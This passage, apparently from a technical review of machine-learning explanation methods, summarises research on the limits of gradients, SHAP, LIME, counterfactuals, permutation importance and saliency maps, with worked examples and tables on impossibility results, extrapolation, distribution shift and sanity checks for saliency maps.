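| Gradient | all differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree; wiggly near-linear functions | functions whose slope, and its rate of change, are bounded; polynomials of bounded degree and coefficients |
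| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees of limited depth; functions constant on the cells of a known grid |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual found by local search | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | trees of limited depth; functions with bounded slope, if the user also gets the score at the counterfactual |
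| Nearest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP averages the model's output over large parts of the data. But each of these averages, except the overall average, keeps at least one feature at its actual value, so SHAP depends only on the overall average and on the model's output for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. With continuous features, a randomly drawn input almost never shares a value exactly. A tree of unlimited depth can make its regions small enough to fit any sample without changing its output on the inputs that do share a value, and it can adjust the overall average separately.

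Günther and colleagues hold the attribution fixed and change what the model does on almost every other input. This is nearly the reverse of the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which the model stays fixed near the input while the attribution changes.

The result for sums of one-feature trees is consistent with the guarantee that SHAP is exact for additive models, because SHAP gives only one point on each feature's curve. If the curves can jump arbitrarily, one point gives no information about the next. Günther and colleagues argue that requesting more explanations does not get around the negative results, because any finite number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative.

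An explanation can be informative if we know more about the model, such as a limit on a tree's depth or on how fast a slope can change. Otherwise, the explanation has to include a claim about a whole region of inputs, as an anchor with precision 1 or a nearest counterfactual does. Günther and colleagues propose doing the same for gradients by supplying a radius and a bound on how fast the gradient changes within it. This makes gradients informative for all functions with a bounded slope.

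But an outsider who can only query the model cannot confirm the extra fact that its slope never changes quickly, because the output could rise and fall sharply between any two inputs they tried. The developer would have to guarantee it, perhaps by building the model so that it holds, and the user would have to trust the developer or examine the model's internals. For these reasons, Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations are fit for audits or regulation.

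One objection is that an applicant wants to understand one decision, not to reconstruct the bank's model, and the gradient at x = 1 is the correct slope there whatever the model does elsewhere. Günther and colleagues answer that nobody can judge an explanation algorithm by isolated explanations, and that the algorithms themselves probe the model on other inputs. A more practical answer is that applicants can't change their income by an infinitely small amount, so any advice they can act on has to hold over some range. The gradient supports such advice only with a further assumption.

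### Recourse and robustness

Both sets of results do not rule out a method made for one purpose, and recourse is a natural candidate because its goal is so concrete. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that even this goal conflicts with another reasonable demand, robustness.

They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can get the result they want by moving their features a distance of at most δ, it points in a direction that leads there. The desired result is some gain in the output, such as an increase of at least τ. The attribution's length doesn't matter, and if several directions work, it can point in any of them. An attribution is robust if it changes continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar explanations.

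For f(x) = x², with δ = 1 and τ = 0.5, moving left by 1 changes the output by (x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x, which is at least τ if x is at most 0.25. By symmetry, moving right is enough if x is at least −0.25. So the attribution must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. Either sign is acceptable in between, but a continuous attribution must pass through zero to go from negative to positive. At that point it gives no direction, although the person could succeed by moving either way.

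SmoothGrad's attribution for x² is 2x, which is robust but equals zero at x = 0, so it doesn't show which way to change x there. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both robust and recourse sensitive. Such a model exists for every goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the input changes, except goals that are impossible or already met.

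Integrated gradients can mislead someone about which way to change an input. For the bell-shaped function exp(−x²) with baseline 0, the score is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. A person at x = 2 who wants a lower output, and can move by at most 1, has to move right. Someone who takes the negative score as a direction would move left, which raises the output.

Counterfactual explanations provide recourse but not robustness. Suppose a model rejects every applicant inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin and accepts everyone else. The nearest counterfactual is (1, 0) for an applicant at (0.01, 0) and (−1, 0) for one at (−0.01, 0). Both applicants would be accepted if they followed this advice, but it sends them in opposite directions even though they are almost identical.

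Fokkema and colleagues also tried the methods on a model that checks profile pictures, using 53 grey-scale pictures made from an icon. The model accepts a picture if its contrast, the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, is high enough. For one rejected picture, every method returned a flat map. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel zero, and SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score. A version of LIME that treated the person and the background as two patches gave every pixel a large positive score. Making the whole picture lighter or darker doesn't change the contrast, so none of these maps would have helped the user, who only needed to darken the background.

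The conflict arises wherever the set of inputs that should move left partly overlaps the set that should move right. Fokkema and colleagues therefore expect it in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with one squared term added. It disappears when the accepted region is convex, as it is for linear classifiers. A straight line between two points in a convex region never leaves it, so each input has a single nearest accepted input, which moves smoothly as the input changes.

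For other models, they suggest giving people the full set of directions that work. The applicant near the centre of the circle would then learn that every direction leads out, and the list would hardly change after a small move. If a system can give only one direction, they would put recourse before robustness. That is the right priority, because people can still follow advice that changes abruptly between similar applicants, but a zero gives them nothing to follow. Judging explanations by their stability can miss this problem. For x², the gradient is stable and is informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues, but it gives the person at x = 0 no advice.

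### How far the theorems reach

These impossibility results all concern worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues define a method's specificity and sensitivity by its performance on the least favourable model in each set, so a method could fail their test and still be right about most models that people train.

The quadratic belongs to a family that they analyse, axⁿ − x. For ax² − x with the same baseline, the attribution at x = 1 is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the two have opposite signs for every a between 0.5 and 2.5. How often the attribution's sign matches the slope's depends on which models in the family are likely. If a is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 3, the signs match a third of the time. If the range is 0 to 10, they match 80% of the time.

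A reader who knew that the model had the form ax² − x could do better than either figure by calculating the slope exactly as 5 × attribution + 4, which gives +1 for an attribution of −0.6. This agrees with both sets of theorems. The attribution determines the slope if the reader knows that the model belongs to a small class like this one, but is useless if they know only that it belongs to a rich class.

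The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not fully cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. The same paper shows that gradients can be used to answer questions about a very small neighbourhood of the input, whose size depends on how fast the slope changes. If the slope at the input is s and changes by at most β per unit, it keeps its sign up to a distance of |s|/β. For x² − x at x = 1, s is 1 and β is 2, so the distance is 0.5, and the slope does reach zero at x = 0.5. For the wiggly line, β is 10,000, so even at its steepest slope of 11, the sign is guaranteed only up to a distance of about 0.001.

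The evidence is mixed on whether trained networks resemble the quadratic or the wiggly line. Smilkov and colleagues found unstable derivatives, as the wiggly line would produce. But Günther and colleagues cite work on image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, so developers may be able to get informative gradients without losing much accuracy.

The limits on real models may also be too loose to help. Real decision trees have limited depth, so the negative result for SHAP on trees of any depth does not strictly apply to them. But the proof that SHAP is informative for trees of depth K uses samples of at least 2ᴷ inputs, which is over a million for a depth of 20. And "informative" means only that complexity falls, however slightly. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say how much information an explanation carries, or how much a user would need, so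 their positive results are much weaker than their negative ones.

*Signal or noise?* (2026) compares trained networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data for the same task, with different random seeds, all performed well, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52. For recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter, the correlation was 0.57. Two networks can be equally accurate and still compute different functions, in which case their attributions ought to differ, so the paper goes too far when it appeals to the principle that functionally equivalent models should have similar attributions. Still, the result suggests that good accuracy on a fixed dataset does not narrow the possible models enough to determine the attributions.

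Correlated features may cause a similar instability. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of others. (Completeness here describes the ranking and does not require scores to add up.) They say that ranking two such features is like tossing a coin, and propose averaging SHAP scores over many models. They report checking their theorems by computer, which guards against errors in the proofs but not against definitions that don't fit practice well.

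Even for linear models, the guarantee covers only what the model computes, while many users want to know how a feature relates to the thing being predicted. Suppose one sensor records temperature plus an electrical error, and a second sensor records only the error. The model x₁ − x₂, which subtracts the second reading from the first, predicts the temperature perfectly. The second reading has no statistical association with temperature, but its coefficient is −1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) collects proofs that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give suppressors non-zero importance. These scores describe the model correctly, but a developer who took the second sensor for a spurious feature and removed it would put the electrical error back into every prediction.

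## What happens to explanations on unfamiliar inputs?

Training constrains a model's output only on inputs that resemble the training examples. On other inputs, the output can be almost anything. Many explanation methods create such inputs by deleting, shuffling or mixing features, then record the model's output. Explanations can also involve such inputs when the world changes after deployment and real inputs no longer resemble the training data.

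### Two models that agree on all real data

Suppose two features, a and b, are always equal. They could be readings from two sensors that measure the same quantity, which ranges from −2 to 2 and averages 0. Now take two models:

f = a

g = a + 100(a − b)

For every real input, a − b is 0, so f and g return the same output and no test on real data can distinguish them. At (1, 1), for example, both return 1.

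Interventional SHAP computes v(S), the average output with the features in S fixed, by letting the other features vary independently of the fixed ones. When it fixes a at 1, b still averages 0, so g averages 101. When it fixes b at 1, g averages −100. The scores for g are therefore 101 for a and −100 for b, while those for f are 1 and 0.

Observational SHAP averages only over cases that match the fixed values. If a is 1, b must be too, so both models' outputs average 1. The first feature fixed adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½ in both models.

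The scores add up to 1 in every case, so completeness does not favour either version. Interventional SHAP detects a real difference between f and g, but only by querying them on inputs that never occur, such as (1, −1), where g returns 201. Observational SHAP uses only real inputs, but it gives b half the credit for the output of f, which ignores b. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a choice between explanations that reflect the model and explanations that reflect correlations in the data.

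The problem extends beyond duplicate features. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that if d hidden factors generate n features with little noise, the features obey n − d constraints like a − b = 0. Adding a multiple of the left side of such a constraint to a model leaves its output on real data unchanged but can change its interventional scores. They warn that a dishonest developer could use this to make a model's explanations look better than its behaviour.

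### Arguments for each version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make a causal case for interventional SHAP in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the outside world. To find one input's effect, we should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they normally do, which gives the interventional average. An input that the program does not use then always gets a score of zero.

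Janzing and colleagues also point out an inconsistency in SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) observationally but approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong, so they object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the observational average more accurately.

Frye and colleagues defend the observational version because, they argue, a model's output on impossible inputs is meaningless. They tested this on 10,000 artificial points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard tool for detecting outliers, classified all the points correctly.

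A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the five odd features. Interventional explanations failed about a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two-thirds of the time at the highest. Observational explanations failed much less often. The errors arose because combining features from two ordinary points often produced a new outlier.

Someone who asks why the forest flagged a point wants to know how that point differs from normal ones. Interventional SHAP obscures the difference by averaging over mixed inputs that are artificial outliers, even though the forest really does return these outputs for them.

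Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and tested one example of each kind. In the loan example, they trained a logistic regression to predict default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

Their other example used measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores. Interventional scores improved when they switched to a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. So a researcher who wants to learn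 about the data can change the model instead of the explanation method.

These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because the measure of success often favours one version from the start. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the feature's interventional score, so the interventional ranking was bound to do better in the loan test. Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments comparing both versions with each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model.

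The loan test also assumes that applicants can change one feature while the others stay the same. In model g, raising a by 1 would raise the output by 101 if b stayed the same, but by only 1 if b changed with it. An applicant whose income and tax payments move together is in the second situation, so scores that describe the model correctly could still badly mislead them.

Observational SHAP can give a score to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features of 25,535 people in a US health survey. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the explanation, it received a score because it correlates with the four features, and their scores fell. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses other features as a stand-in for a protected attribute that its developer removed.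 But it also makes the scores depend on which features the analyst lists.

Observational SHAP is also harder to compute. With many continuous features, few or no cases in the data match the fixed values, so the analyst must estimate how the remaining features would vary. Chen and colleagues assume the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, while Frye and colleagues train an extra model, so in both cases the explanation depends on a second model as well as the one being explained.

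A further option is to use knowledge of how the features affect each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes scores for a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features. An earlier proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose b is a copy of a, so that changing a changes b but not the reverse:

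| Version | Scores for f at (1, 1) | Scores for g at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (1, 0) | (101, −100) |
| Observational | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Causal | (1, 0) | (51, −50) |
| Asymmetric, with observational averages | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The causal scores for g are still large because they include the effect of setting b without changing a. The asymmetric scores avoid impossible inputs and give b a score of zero in f, but they cannot distinguish f from g. Both methods also require the analyst to know that b copies a.

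Sarpong and Commey associate interventional scores with debugging and observational ones with measuring how well features predict. They report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer observational scores for risk management, because interventional scores can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

### Shuffling features in trained models

Trained models can behave like model g, even though g might look contrived. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained a linear regression with interaction terms on 506 records of Boston house prices. It explained about 92% of the variation in prices on held-out data. For one house, it predicted a price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), while the actual price was 8.8. SHAP gave the property tax rate a score of 448 for this house.

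SHAP computed that score by querying the model on mixtures of this house's features and other houses' features, and the model predicted a price of −1,000 for one of these mixtures. Across the dataset, scores for highway access were as low as about −400, so the two features had large scores of opposite sign, like a and b in model g. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect overall on a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data.

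Many other methods query models on mixed inputs. The best known is permutation importance, which measures how much a feature matters to a model overall:

importance of feature j = error after shuffling feature j across the dataset − original error

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the importance score depends on the model's output for pregnant men.

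One experiment used artificial data in which ten features contributed to the outcome with known weights. The first five had equal weights, so they should have tied in importance. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three equally weighted features, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. The ranking for the linear models was still correct.

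To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on data with two correlated features, of which only the first affected the outcome. The data lay along the diagonal of a square, but shuffling a feature's values spread the queries over the whole square, including two nearly empty corners. A decision tree fills an empty corner by extending regions from where there is data. Some of these regions depended on the irrelevant feature, so shuffling it changed the forest's output. Neural networks trained on such data disagreed widely in those corners.

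So the forest does respond to the irrelevant feature, as the importance score indicates, but mostly on inputs it will rarely receive. The score is misleading for someone who wants to know which features affect the forest's ordinary predictions.

One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. The method that Borgonovo and colleagues propose does this in four steps:

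1. Convert each feature to a bell-curve scale according to the rank of its values.
2. Predict the feature from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors across the dataset and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values always stay within the range of the real ones. If the features depend on each other as they would in a multivariate normal distribution (a Gaussian copula), the altered data follow the same distribution as the real data. In the Boston regression, the method reduced the importance of the share of land zoned for large plots from about 220 to 0.72.

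Another remedy is to retrain the model. Hooker and Mentch remove or shuffle a feature in the training data, train a new model and measure the loss of accuracy. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation importance, which shuffles a feature without retraining, but quite unimportant after retraining. They note that an analyst choosing features by the shuffling scores might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have harmed the later analysis.

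Both remedies measure only the information that a feature does not share with others. When a and b are always equal, each predicts the other perfectly, so shuffling has nothing to change, and a model retrained without one can use the other. Both features therefore get zero importance, even though f and g depend on nothing else. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated features together and retraining, which would show that a and b matter as a pair.

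Keeping the changes small does not fully solve the problem either. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots divide a feature's range into narrow intervals. For the real cases in each interval, they move the feature from one edge to the other and average the change in output. They then add up these averages along the range. For g, moving a from 0.9 to 1.1 while b stays at 1 raises the output by 20.2, whereas a real increase of 0.2 in both features would raise it by only 0.2. The queries are close to real data, but g changes so steeply that even a small departure from the data gives a misleading result.

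The gradient of g has the same problem, since it is (101, −100) everywhere. Hooker and Mentch write that gradients and LIME are not affected by extrapolation because they use the model's behaviour close to real data. That is true only if the model does not change sharply just outside the data.

### Scoring explanations by deletion

Researchers often score an explanation by deleting the features it ranks highest, for example by replacing them with averages, and measuring how far the model's output falls. The explanation scores higher if the output falls further. Chen and colleagues used this kind of test in their loan experiment.

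Deleting features creates unfamiliar inputs, and the output may change because of that unfamiliarity. For g at (1, 1), replacing a with 0 lowers the output from 1 to −100, and replacing b with 0 raises it to 101. Replacing both lowers it only to 0. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that each has a large effect, although the model never produces such outputs in use.

A test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this by deleting the top-ranked features from all the training data and training a new model. Because the new model was trained on inputs without those features, a loss of accuracy means the deleted features carried information that the remaining ones lack.

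But the retrained model may not work like the original. For f, the explanation (1, 0) is exact. After ROAR deletes a, the new model can use b instead and lose no accuracy, so the exact explanation gets the worst possible score. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but it also means that ROAR tests a different model. Deletion without retraining tests the original model on unfamiliar inputs. When features are correlated, neither method directly measures what the original model relies on in ordinary use.

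### When the world changes

Suppose the sensors behind a and b drift apart after deployment, and an input arrives with a = 1 and b = 0.9. Model f still returns 1, but g returns 11. Accuracy on earlier data could not have revealed this difference, nor could observational SHAP, which gave f and g the same scores. The interventional scores of 101 and −100 would have been a warning. This is a reason to compute them even when they rely on inputs that are impossible today, since those inputs may occur later.

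The score of 448 for the Boston house can be read in the same way. Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that the SHAP values are unreliable, and they are right if the goal is to explain the predicted price of that house. But the score also shows that the regression could return absurd prices for a district with an unusual combination of features.

Observational SHAP becomes outdated in another way when the relationship between features changes. It fills in missing features using past data, so it would keep setting b to 1 whenever a is 1 until someone updated the data. Updating the data can also change scores even when the model and the input stay the same. If the average of a rises from 0 to 0.8, the interventional score of a in model f at (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.2. A team that monitors explanations therefore has to check whether a change in the scores comes from the inputs, the model or the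 baseline data.

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same. In concept shift, the relationship itself changes. Either can affect some groups more than others. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that unequal explanations are unfair even if the decisions are equal. They trace the inequality to unrepresentative data, to a mismatch between the explanation method and the model, and to differences in how far people can act on the explanations.

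Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, measured such effects for LIME. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, trained neural networks and logistic regressions to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and checked how often LIME's surrogate made the same prediction as the model. Their main measure was the difference in this agreement rate between the two groups.

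In the covariate shift experiment, the training data omitted part of the disadvantaged group, so the remaining members covered only part of the test data's range for one feature, L. In the concept shift experiment, L affected the outcome differently in the two groups. That relationship differed between groups at one time, but a model faces a similar problem when a relationship changes after training.

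| Difference between groups in LIME's agreement with the model, in percentage points | 20% overlap in L | Full overlap in L | Moderate concept shift | High concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, group included as a feature | 4.46 | 0.18 | 1.47 | 5.92 |
| Neural network, group left out | 0.84 | 0.18 | 3.70 | 27.63 |
| Logistic regression, group included | 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
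| Logistic regression, group left out | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In the covariate-shift simulation, group membership had no direct effect on the outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that models trained on the incomplete data learned a spurious connection between the two, which would explain why including group membership made the explanations less equal.

Leaving the group out had the opposite effect on the neural network under concept shift. In that simulation, a higher L made a "yes" more likely in one group and less likely in the other. The groups also had different typical values of L, so the network could often infer a person's group from L. It probably learned a function that bends sharply between the groups, which LIME's straight line could not fit.

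Under concept shift, LIME's explanations of logistic regression were almost equally faithful for both groups, because LIME can easily approximate a nearly linear model. But the gap in the model's accuracy between the groups grew as the shift increased, because a single linear formula that leaves out the group cannot represent opposite effects in two groups. Explanations can therefore be equally faithful for both groups even when the model works much worse for one of them.

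The results on real data were less consistent. Mhasawade and colleagues used census records of 48,842 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They removed men who worked at least a given number of hours a week from the training data, but kept women who did. As the overlap in working hours rose from 20% to 100%, the gap fell from 4.61 to 2.94 points for a neural network that did not use gender, but rose from 0.50 to 2.93 points for one that did. They suggest that gender belongs in the model for the census data but not in the simulation, which may explain the difference. The study covers only LIME, and a developer cannot assume from it that more representative training data will make explanations equally faithful for everyone.

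## Do saliency maps show what a network relies on?

A saliency map for a picture of a dog often highlights the dog. Viewers expect that, so the map looks right whether or not the network relied on the dog. Nobody can check by reading the network, so researchers have made changes whose effects they could predict, altering a network's weights, the coding of its inputs or the cues in its training data, and checked whether the maps responded as expected.

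### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so a map that explains the network should change if someone replaces them with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on a photo classifier and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They started at the output layer and worked back towards the input, randomising more layers each time and redrawing the maps.

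They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new images, so their maps should not resemble those of a network that had learned the task.

One of the methods they tested was guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient backward layer by layer but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

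| Method | What happened when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The object stayed visible, but the signs of the scores changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed |

The maps that hardly changed were also the most similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues show how structure alone can produce edges in the map for a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. In an area of uniform brightness, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. The gradient can change only near an edge, so the map can outline objects even if the filter is random.

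Integrated gradients kept the object visible for another reason. With a black baseline, it multiplies each pixel's score by its brightness. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 1, 1), the trained network's gradient is (0.5, −2, 3, −1), and the random network's is (−1, 0.4, −2, 2). Multiplying gives (0, 0, 3, −1) and (0, 0, −2, 2). Both maps highlight the two bright pixels and leave the background blank, although the scores at those pixels have opposite signs in the two maps.

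Many heat maps show only absolute values, which hides this disagreement. In the photo classifier, the rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A developer using integrated gradients should therefore plot the signs.

### Why some methods ignore the last layers

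Guided backpropagation is one of a family of methods that send a relevance score back through the network using their own rules instead of the ordinary gradient. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight of these methods and found that the maps from all but DeepLIFT were nearly independent of the later layers.

Several of these methods pass back only positive contributions. They multiply a vector of starting scores by one matrix per layer, and none of the matrices has a negative entry. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, multiplying by many such matrices makes every starting vector point in nearly the same direction.

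A network with two neurons per layer is enough to show this. Suppose each layer sends 70% of the first neuron's relevance and 40% of the second's to the first neuron in the layer below, and the rest to the second. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the one for "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Explanation for "cat" | Explanation for "dog" |
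|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

After ten layers, the scores for "cat" and "dog" differ by less than 0.00001. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this. For example, if its rows are (1, −1) and (1, 1), the two vectors stay at right angles through any number of layers.

The same thing happened in a real network. For one picture, Sixt and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), with a rule that keeps only positive contributions, to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, and the differences between the two maps added up to less than 0.0004 over all pixels. The maps were almost identical even though nothing had been randomised, so they were useless for finding out why the network preferred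 one animal to the other.

DeepLIFT's maps don't converge because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that feature, the maps did converge, which is good evidence that the interaction prevents convergence. Their theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLUs make the calculation non-linear. They cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

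Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the 2018 study's code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. So the maps seem to depend on the early layers but not the later ones.

Newer methods can have the same weakness. For SplitLRP, a method in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps made before and after randomising a network's last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such maps show the information the network uses, rather than scores for the inputs. Even under this interpretation, the maps could not show whether that information counted for or against a class.

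### Does the result depend on the task?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the images in the 2018 study were too simple for the test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may do so too. The two maps could then be similar even if the method works perfectly.

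Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map would look different from a random network's map. In one, they placed two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group, here the espresso. The network was right about 77% of the time. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photos for a random network. In another, they drew shapes next to digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. For each network, both methods highlighted the object that network was trained to name.

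These results are compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that probably differed in their early layers as well as their late ones, so a method that depends on the early layers but not the late ones could still pass. Guided backpropagation may therefore show which object a network has learned to detect, but not why the network assigned one class rather than another. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mainly example maps, and they do not claim to have shown that guided backpropagation is reliable. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

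### Should a faithful map always change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. They point out that pure noise gets an excellent score. SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, depends on how the pixels of two images vary together. The pixels of two random noise maps do not, so their SSIM is close to zero and the noise passes the test. This favours noisy methods, including the plain gradient.

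Binder and colleagues also show that some maps should stay partly the same when a network's layers are randomised. Suppose a network's early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake. If only the later layers are randomised, the new network cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both times. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When they randomised one layer in such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original outputs, so its maps should have stayed similar too.

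Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method highlighted and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient or integrated gradients. But like other deletion-based scoring, this test queries the network on unfamiliar images. Blurring an object will also lower the score of most networks that recognise it, so a method that only outlines objects could do well. Nor does the test show whether a map distinguishes between two classes, which is where Sixt and colleagues found the failure.

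Researchers now use the randomisation test on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and weigh them against each other. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both report that the maps from their own new methods change greatly when the weights are randomised. This rules out maps that depend only on the image, but it doesn't show that the maps are faithful, because noise would pass the same test.

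### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same shift, m, to every input and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. If a neuron in that layer computes w·x + b, replacing b with b − w·m gives the same result as before. The weights, gradients and outputs all stay the same, so the shift should not change the saliency map.

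Suppose a in the linear function 2a − 3b + 1 is a temperature of 3 °C. Converting it to kelvins adds about 273, and the function becomes 2a − 3b − 545. At b = 0, the output is still 7 and the gradient is still (2, −3). But when the gradient is multiplied by the input, the score for a is now 552 instead of 6. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores, because zero is now absolute zero instead of the freezing point of water. With the average temperature, 1 °C, as the baseline, a scores 4 in either unit.

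Kindermans and colleagues found these effects in a digit classifier. One version received pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other received the same pixels coded from −1 to 0:

| Method | Same map for both codings? |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Yes |
| Gradient × input | No |
| Integrated gradients, zero as baseline | No |
| Integrated gradients, black image as baseline | Yes |

A pixel value of zero meant black in one coding and white in the other, which explains the third row. SmoothGrad had the same result as whichever method it averaged.

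When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the network to ignore it, the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps even with a black baseline. Using the checkerboard as the baseline would have removed it, but someone would have to know about the shift to choose that baseline. Researchers who follow Sarpong and Commey's advice to report the baseline should also say how the inputs are coded, because readers can't interpret "zero" without knowing the coding.

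A method that barely depends on the network can easily pass this test. An edge detector would pass, because adding the same brightness to every pixel doesn't move the edges.

### Planting a cue

Neither kind of test shows whether a map identifies the feature that a network uses. To find out, researchers add a spurious feature to the training images, confirm that the network has learned to use it, and check whether the explanations reveal it.

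Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three types of explanation: attributions, scores for human concepts, and lists of the most influential training examples. The methods were ineffective for users who did not know the spurious feature in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also gave false alarms, appearing to show that a network used a planted cue when it did not.

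False alarms matter most when few networks use a spurious feature. Suppose 10% do, and the maps raise suspicion about 80% of those and 30% of the rest. Only about 23% of the suspected networks would actually use one.

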